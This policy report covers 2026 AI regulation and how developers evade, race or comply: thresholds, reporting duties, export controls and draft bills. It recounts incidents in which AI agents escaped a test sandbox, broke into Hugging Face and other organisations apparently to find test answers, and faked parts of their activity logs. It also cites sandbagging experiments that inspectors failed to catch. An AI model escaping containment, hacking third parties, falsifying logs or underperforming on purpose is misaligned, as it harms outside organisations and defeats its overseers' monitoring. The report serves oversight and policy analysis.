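### Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026

A developer that releases early must also expect the government to leave released models alone. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) describes this as a significant new use of export control powers.

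Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). An unnamed source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said Anthropic had already completed the government's pre-release testing of Fable and received approval to launch it. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then planned to release it in stages.

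The government later withdrew the controls on Anthropic, but the episode suggests that early release is poor protection, because a model that runs on the developer's own computers can be switched off within hours. Keeping the models in-house might not have avoided the problem either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the notice lifting the controls, and the notice shows that the controls also covered "deemed exports". These include giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so the controls could have applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

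Investors complained about the uncertainty. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, says it's hard to build when there is "a moving target". In the same article, the start-up founder Siméon Campos predicts that companies could game whatever benchmarks the government adopts. As far as is known, Anthropic and OpenAI have complied.

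### Shortened safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, when it had previously allowed months. The people interviewed blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, though the date alone would also fit a rush to release models before the EU deadline, which was less than four months away.

Shorter tests are therefore weak evidence of a race against regulation, but better evidence that developers will cut testing when they are in a hurry for any reason. A rule that rewarded companies for launching before a certain date would probably lead them to cut testing too.

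A rule that makes paperwork due by each launch can also lead developers to rush their tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites METR's argument that reporting at regular intervals would avoid this incentive.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on an isolated computer system, with their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, as far as anyone knows without being told to. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

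Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had acted days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI told the public more than the law seems to have required, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

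OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research conduct a limited investigation. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed its security failures. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May.

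That silence is the best evidence of secrecy here, but the motive is unclear. OpenAI might have feared new restrictions, or the lawsuits and embarrassment that any company would fear after an accident.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

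Arnold and Llerena think the attack might meet the first two conditions. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, though they may have been using every available means to finish their task, without trying to deceive anyone. The case for deception is stronger now, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. As for the exclusion of tests, OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills in a controlled setting, and presumably didn't expect an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

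The third condition is the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less than California's definition of a catastrophe requires. An official would need details of an incident to judge what it implies about future risk, but the report is supposed to provide those details. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same weakness.

This is a gap in the law rather than evasion, because OpenAI did not arrange the attack to fall outside the definition. But the next company to have such an accident will know that it may not need to report it.

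Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission would gain its enforcement powers two days later. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an EU official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. They may have done so because European law requires reports of serious incidents. Anthropic may also have found disclosure easier once OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

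### Whether EU law covers research

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the Commission's inquiry. According to Constantin's account of the story, the AI Office judged the documents that companies first volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't escape. Stanciuc adds that the formal investigations might be delayed until January 2027, and that people familiar with the matter think the attacks could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

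The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls the law's coverage of internal use an open question but argues that this exemption is narrow. It protects work on a model only until someone starts using it, and a company that gives its staff an AI system to work with has arguably put that system into service.

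Article 2(6) separately exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Pistillo would limit this exemption to research that isn't aimed at products. A company could claim it for a small model built to study how neural networks work, but not for an agent that makes its commercial models train more efficiently.

Another obstacle is that the duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model "on the market", which sounds like a sale. Pistillo answers this with the Act's Recital 97, under which a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. Developers usually do this when they use a model internally, because a model needs software and access to data before it can do much work.

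Companies could reply that the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could make this argument more easily for a model that sorts office email than for one that builds its next product.

Pistillo's argument is stronger for everyday internal use of AI than for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's hacking test looks like testing before release, unless its staff or customers were already using the models involved. The argument also applies only if someone in the EU uses the system or its output, so an American company might avoid the law by keeping both away from its European staff.

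### Internal models and rules tied to release

Developers kept their best models in-house before there were rules triggered by release, so the practice alone doesn't show that such rules cause it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo cites a METR finding that in early 2026, companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

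The gap may have grown since. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model was ahead of its best released model on the company's capability index by about six months of progress at the recent industry rate, or three months if progress is now twice as fast. This measure differs from the earlier one and covers only one company, so the two don't establish a trend.

A growing gap would not by itself show that laws had caused it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts that the gap will widen for commercial reasons, because a company with a model that speeds up research will want to keep it from rivals. The duties that come with a release also cost little compared with the sales a developer would lose by not releasing. So far, the evidence is more consistent with rules missing much of companies' internal work than with rules causing companies to keep work internal. That could change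 if a rule made release very expensive.

Some companies have let outsiders examine their internal models, though no law required it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is releasing anything. But any company could quit before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not disclose its departure to the public. Participants could also remove private details. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected what it pressed them on.

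### Threats to leave and products held back

Although moving abroad doesn't free a company from rules that follow its customers, companies have threatened to leave, and some have held products back.

| Company | Threat or action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said in May 2023 that it might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act | Said within days that it had no plans to leave |
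| Apple | Announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features from EU users | Brought them to iPhones there by April 2025 |
| Meta | Said in July 2024 that it would withhold models that handle images as well as text from the EU | Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied those rights to EU companies |
| Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents | Moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 | Meta agreed to buy it that December, and China said it would review the deal |

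OpenAI did not carry out its threat. Its training summaries now name a company in Dublin as the provider of its models, so it has chosen to be established in the EU. It also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the bill would chill the AI economy. Three states have since passed AI safety laws, and OpenAI is still based in San Francisco.

The withheld products are better evidence, because the companies offered them elsewhere at the same time, and competition doesn't explain that difference. But Apple blamed Europe's competition law, and Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training. The AI Act's safety duties didn't keep GPT-5 or Gemini 3 out of the EU. Soares notes that Meta refused to sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, but that is a much smaller step than leaving a market.

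According to The Next Web, the EU asked Anthropic for access to Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, the same month the US government restricted the model. This case is harder to classify because European regulation may have had little to do with the delay.

Manus moved, but probably more for access to American investors and technology than to escape a safety rule. The Chinese companies that trained models in South-East Asia similarly went there for the chips. China's review of Manus shows that a government can still pursue a company that has left the country.

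A developer that is already abroad may not need to move. The AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although several others have released strong models. Some of the others may not have filed yet, and the lab found the summaries very hard to locate. A company that publishes its model's weights can reach European users without an office or sales in Europe that the regulator could threaten.

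### Companies that asked for stricter rules

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

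OpenAI's conduct shows that companies facing the threat of regulation do not always race or hide. It fits the theory that firms restrain themselves to influence the rules they expect, but it could also be an ordinary reaction to a serious accident. The request required little sacrifice from the company, because it came in the last days of the legislative session and concerned a kind of incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

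KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger levels. They did so while publicly suggesting they were open to pausing. These positions are consistent if each company would accept a slowdown that also binds its rivals but fears slowing down alone.

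On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for a shared slowdown, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that EU law already requires much of what Amodei described, although his post never mentions Europe.

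Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and the freedom to publish what they find. That would go well beyond what current American law requires, and beyond the separate arrangement under which Anthropic redacted METR's November study.

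## Which rule designs provoke the least evasion and racing

Developers facing a restriction can stay under its threshold, understate what their models can do, move or hide their work, or release early. Legislators can write rules to discourage each of these responses, but discouraging one sometimes encourages another. Researchers have measured the effects of a few designs in banking, antitrust law and other fields. The case for the other designs relies on theory and the judgement of people who work on AI policy.

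### One line or several steps

Dividing a rule's burden into steps can reduce evasion. Take the hypothetical developer with a $900 million training run. With a single line at 10^26 FLOP and a fixed burden of $100 million above it, the developer stopped at the line, where it earned $820 million and had no duties. If the burden is instead $50 million above 10^26 FLOP and another $50 million above 2 × 10^26, the largest run still leaves $800 million, but a middle-sized run leaves $830 million. The developer therefore trains the middle-sized model, which the law covers. It also gains less from concealing the largest run, so an expected fine of $70 million is enough to deter concealment, compared with $80 million under the single line.

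The developer in this example stops exactly at the second threshold. American banks behaved similarly when regulators added steps in 2019. Bunching below the old threshold declined, but banks bunched below two of the new ones. Steps therefore seem to reduce threshold gaming without ending it, though the new categories also made the rules lighter for some banks, which may explain part of the change.

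Legislators can give developers little reason to avoid the lowest compute threshold by attaching only a cheap duty to it. For example, a duty to register and report total compute might start at 10^25 FLOP and cost $1 million a year. The developer would have to cut even its smallest planned run by a factor of ten to avoid the duty, which isn't worth doing to save $1 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to monitor compute use below the main threshold, so that officials can spot developers who split up a run or pay another company to do part of it. It also describes a 2024 proposal under which developers of smaller models would register them and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would need an approved safety plan and a permit before training.

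Separate thresholds for particular fields are easier to game. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, much lower than its general one, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Officials would have struggled to check how much of a model's data was biological, and a developer could have avoided the lower threshold by adding enough other data.

Steps probably have less effect on the other responses. If the steps depend on test results, a developer has less reason to hide a slightly higher score, because it brings only slightly heavier duties. Nobody has measured this effect.

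### Fixed and revisable definitions

Better training methods weaken any fixed compute threshold over time, so somebody has to be able to change it.

An early version of California's SB 53 gave the state's Attorney General this power. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed the power before passing the bill. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

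Instead, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Under the law, the department should favour definitions that are simple to apply, that let a company know early whether it will be covered, if possible before training starts, and that let outsiders verify who is covered. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds, and it collected public comments until June 2026.

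The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026, that page listed no report as filed, and the department doesn't appear to have published any findings since.

Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well. A capability index, or a threshold that moves with the industry's largest training run, provides less early certainty.

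None of the three criteria addresses how easily a developer could stay just under the threshold. Early certainty and simplicity help honest companies plan their compliance, but they also make it easier to plan a training run just below the threshold, at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for example. The department could still raise the problem, because the law's stated aim is for the definition to cover models at the frontier.

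European officials have more freedom. The Commission can itself raise or lower the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. A developer that stops training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duties that come with that designation.

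Letting officials designate individual models does poorly on California's criteria, because a company can't know before training whether they will designate its model. It may also shift evasion to testing and disclosure. If a strong test result can bring a small model under the law, its developer has a reason to test it weakly or say little about what it can do. The chance of designation might still deter developers from gaming thresholds even if officials rarely used the power, but no study has tested this.

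Chip export controls show why regulators need to be able to revise a rule. Nvidia's first redesign left its chips nearly as useful to customers, but the one it made after officials revised the limit made them much less useful. But if officials can tighten a rule whenever they like, developers have reason to hide good results (the ratchet effect) and to hurry before the next revision.

Officials could lessen this problem by changing the threshold only on fixed dates or according to a published formula. One formula would adjust it for progress in training methods, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that researchers have no agreed way to calculate this "effective compute". It also cites a survey which found that US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline. For urgent changes, Congress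 could let an agency act first and take public comments afterwards, which would leave developers less time to race ahead of them.

### When duties begin

A duty can begin when a company starts training a model, when its staff start using it, or when the company releases it. Release is the easiest of these for outsiders to see, and California uses it to trigger its main public report. According to the National Law Review, releasing a substantially modified frontier model also triggers the report.

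METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that waiting until public deployment to look for danger is too late. Before release, staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer, or thieves could steal its weights. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier and forecasting them before training begins.

Duties that begin with internal use remove most of the legal advantage of keeping a model in-house. They also leave developers with less to do just before a launch. But when training starts, a regulator can judge a model only by its planned compute and the developer's forecast. If internal use triggers a costly assessment, a developer may describe that use as research or testing, as companies might already do under the EU's research exemption.

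In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model internally to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and is delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so it makes sense for Anthropic to wait longer only if its rivals must too.

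One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the developer's researchers could use it to build the next. Developers would have more reason to release their models, since a secret model would be much less useful to them.

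A developer could game this rule by declaring an unfinished model complete to start the nine-month clock, then adding most of its ability in later "updates". Officials would have to decide how much further training restarts the clock. Auditors would also need to examine what the company's models were doing and judge whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error.

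### Grandfathering and look-back

If a restriction exempts models already on sale, the hypothetical developer may release its model before finishing the safety tests. A look-back that costs the developer as much for released models as for unreleased ones removes that incentive. At a 50% chance of a restriction, releasing immediately is then worth $400 million, compared with $600 million for waiting.

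The evidence for look-back rules is mostly theoretical, because the EU's temporary exemption for existing models was too weak a test. Look-back rules also do little about weights that a developer has already published.

Look-back can be unfair to companies that followed the rules. A developer might test its model for months and release it lawfully, then lose the product because of a restriction that didn't exist when it invested. It would lose as much as a competitor that skipped the tests. Companies that fear this may invest less, including in safety work that pays off only if they can keep selling the model.

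The government could instead promise better treatment to careful developers. Suppose it guarantees that no new restriction will cost the developer of a fully tested model more than $200 million. Waiting is then worth at least

900 − 200q

in millions, where q is the chance of a restriction. That never falls below the $700 million from releasing early, even if the restriction exempts every model already on sale. At a 50% chance, waiting is worth $800 million.

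The "safe harbor" agreements that protected landowners with woodpeckers worked on a similar principle. A promise like this limits what the government can do if a tested model later proves dangerous, so it would need an exception for emergencies. The promise also makes passing the tests very valuable, so developers would be more tempted to game them.

A short grace period, like the 90 days in the chip rule of November 2026, is another compromise. It gives businesses some time to adjust, but too little to make it worth rushing to finish a project before the rule takes effect.

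### Minimum tests and periodic reports

Arnold and Llerena point out that a law can accidentally reward ignorance. If a company has to report the results of its risk assessments, but the law doesn't set a standard for how thorough they must be, the company can report less by assessing less. Penalties for false statements don't fix this, because a company that never ran a test can truthfully say it found nothing.

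A mandatory minimum test would prevent this if it specified how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and what training the testers may do. Testers would need permission to train the model on correct answers, which is the method that worked in the sandbagging experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks such training would probably detect sandbagging if combined with AI auditors that check whether a company trained its models to underperform. That may be too optimistic, given how badly the inspectors did in the sandbagging experiments.

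Minimum tests make it more expensive to be above the threshold, which gives a developer near it more reason to stay below. If the results are due before a launch, the tests can also cause a rush.

METR therefore favours reports at regular intervals. A company that reports every three months gains nothing on its next report by testing less before a launch. The reports can also cover models the company never releases. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) goes further and describes plans for periodic assessments of each company as a whole, since many risks aren't specific to one model.

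The disadvantage of quarterly reports is that a company could use a dangerous model for almost three months before the regulator hears about it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that for urgent incidents a company could send a short notice at once and the details after it has dealt with the problem.

### Confidentiality and people who report problems

Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information may face more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. They propose that the law let companies combine their reports and leave out their names, so that officials learn about a problem without punishing whoever found it. This might make companies more willing to look for problems. But officials can't inspect the company that had an accident if they don't know which one it was, so anonymous reports are better for sharing general lessons than for reporting serious violations.

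Confidential reports also make companies less afraid that rivals will copy their methods, but outsiders can't check the regulator's conclusions without seeing the reports. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict too tightly what officials may pass on about companies' internal models. A state agency that learns of a national security risk may lack the staff or authority to act on it, and the federal officials who could act may never see the report.

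Studies of self-reporting by cartels and polluters provide the best measured evidence that a rule can expose hidden violations, but they don't cover AI companies. METR recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh penalties, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, though it would still prefer auditors.

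Outside testers help only if they can displease the company without risking their access. One person interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side," and blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. A legal right of access would remove that problem, but someone would still have to choose and pay the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI auditors need oversight too.

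Some people want evaluators to work inside AI companies permanently. Leicht's *Send them in* argues that governments should oversee companies rather than individual models, because engineers may make a dangerous decision when they set up a training run, long before any release. A few evaluators from an outside organisation would read the company's internal messages, examine its logs and question its executives. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind. An embedded evaluator is harder to fool with a single staged test, but may become friendly with the staff.

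Requiring companies to publish their research can sometimes replace an auditor's judgement about whether it counts as safety work. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. The share would start at about 5% and rise to perhaps 25% once the system worked. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety work would be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use for free. Too much openness could make the research less useful, though, because companies afraid of revealing trade secrets would avoid running it on their real models.

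### Place of training or access to the market

A rule that applies only to models trained in a particular place gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that data centres and cloud companies could move to places with weaker rules, because customers can use their computers remotely. Customers can also rent chips in another country, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia.

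A rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market is harder to escape by moving. If the hypothetical developer earns a fifth of its $900 million in Europe, it would leave Europe only if the rule cost it more than $180 million. A government with a larger market can therefore impose stricter rules without driving developers out.

Market rules can lead companies to hold products back instead. John Lidiard and colleagues at the research institute GovAI noted in June 2026 that frontier developers have sometimes delayed or withheld model releases in the EU and the UK. Regulation is only one possible reason. A rule based on sales also gives the government little control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, even if that model speeds up the development of everything the company later sells.

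New York's law combines both approaches, so a developer has to keep its training and its customers out of the state to avoid the law entirely.

No single country can stop a race with developers outside its jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, China would take about a year to catch up, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. If that is right, a strict domestic rule could gain some time but would become harder to sustain as China's developers got closer.

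### How much discretion the government keeps

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. Four months earlier, a US licence requirement had led Anthropic to take two models offline.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

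*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

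The bill would require independent evaluators to assess companies and to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

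Critics compare Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July that sets standards for evaluators. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does say Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates research.

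In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replies that the draft bill doesn't include everything the company wants to see in law. He says some of Anthropic's ideas about pacing were too new to have been turned into legislation. The company has also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

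Anthropic's bill would give developers little reason to rush a release or move abroad, because they would rarely expect the government to block a model. But it would also weaken the threat of government action that leads companies to restrain themselves, and it could encourage them to understate what their models can do. The government would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, mostly with evidence the developer holds, so a developer that tested its models poorly would be harder to stop.

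A government with broad discretion can act on incomplete evidence, so developers get less protection from weak testing or from training just below a threshold. But it can also use that discretion to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

The AI Futures Project compares uniform limits on compute with limits based on risk. Under the risk-based limits, outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an irreversible disaster, and the government might cap that chance at 1% a month. The project considers this the best system if officials run it well, because companies would gain by making their models safer and would slow down only when they had reason to. But nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A compute limit applies equally to every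 company, and inspectors can more easily catch an official who ignores a violation.

One compromise is a power to stop a model briefly while a court considers the evidence. If the hypothetical developer earns its $900 million evenly over a year, a 14-day order costs it about $35 million. In the earlier example, it would skip its tests and rush a release only to avoid losing more than $200 million, so the prospect of one such order wouldn't be enough. Enough renewals would push the loss past $200 million, which is a good reason to limit them.

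Governments also have to decide how openly to prepare. The AI Futures Project recommends that they test ways of checking companies' compute use before enforcing any limit on it. This would make later enforcement more credible, which could encourage restraint. But open preparation can also provoke racing. In Boiling Spring Lakes, landowners cleared their trees when officials began mapping the woodpeckers. An AI company that expects a pause could likewise generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it when the pause ends. Officials can reduce this risk by starting to collect records soon after announcing that they will.

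### The designs compared

The table shows whether each design makes a response more or less likely. "Measured" means researchers or public records have documented the behaviour, usually in another industry. "Argued" means the entry relies on theory or expert judgement.

| Design | Staying under a threshold | Understating capability | Moving or hiding work | Releasing early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
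| Duties that rise by steps | Less (measured, banks) | Less (argued) | Less (argued) | Unknown |
| A definition that officials can revise | Less (measured, chips) | More (argued) | Unknown | More (argued) |
| Power to designate models below the line | Less (argued) | More (argued) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Duties that begin with internal use | Unknown | Unknown | Less secrecy, more relocation (argued) | Less (argued) |
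| Look-back | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Less (argued) |
| Minimum tests | More (argued) | Less (measured, AI experiments) | Unknown | More, if due before release (argued) |
| Periodic reports | Unknown | Less (argued) | Less (argued) | Less (argued) |
| Leniency for companies that confess | No effect (argued) | Less (argued) | Less (measured, cartels) | Unknown |
| Duties tied to market access | Unknown | Unknown | Less relocation (argued) | Unknown |
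| Broad and visible reserve power | Less (argued) | More (argued) | Unknown | More (measured, landowners) |
| Reserve power that needs proof in court | Unknown | More (argued) | Less relocation (argued) | Less (argued) |

No entry shows that requiring periodic reports makes evasion, gaming or racing more likely, but this may only mean that nobody has looked. The measured entries also don't show how large the effects would be among AI developers.

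A rule can work as intended and still achieve little, because developers can switch to another response. For example, a large developer that has to assess its internal models might pay an unrelated company to do some of the work. The state laws' rule on companies under common control wouldn't cover that company.

The AI Futures Project found a similar problem in its proposal to make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. A developer could sell compute to another company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. That compute would count as serving a customer even though it was helping to build the developer's next model. The project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors would have to enforce both bans, and companies could no longer use such data even for harmless purposes.
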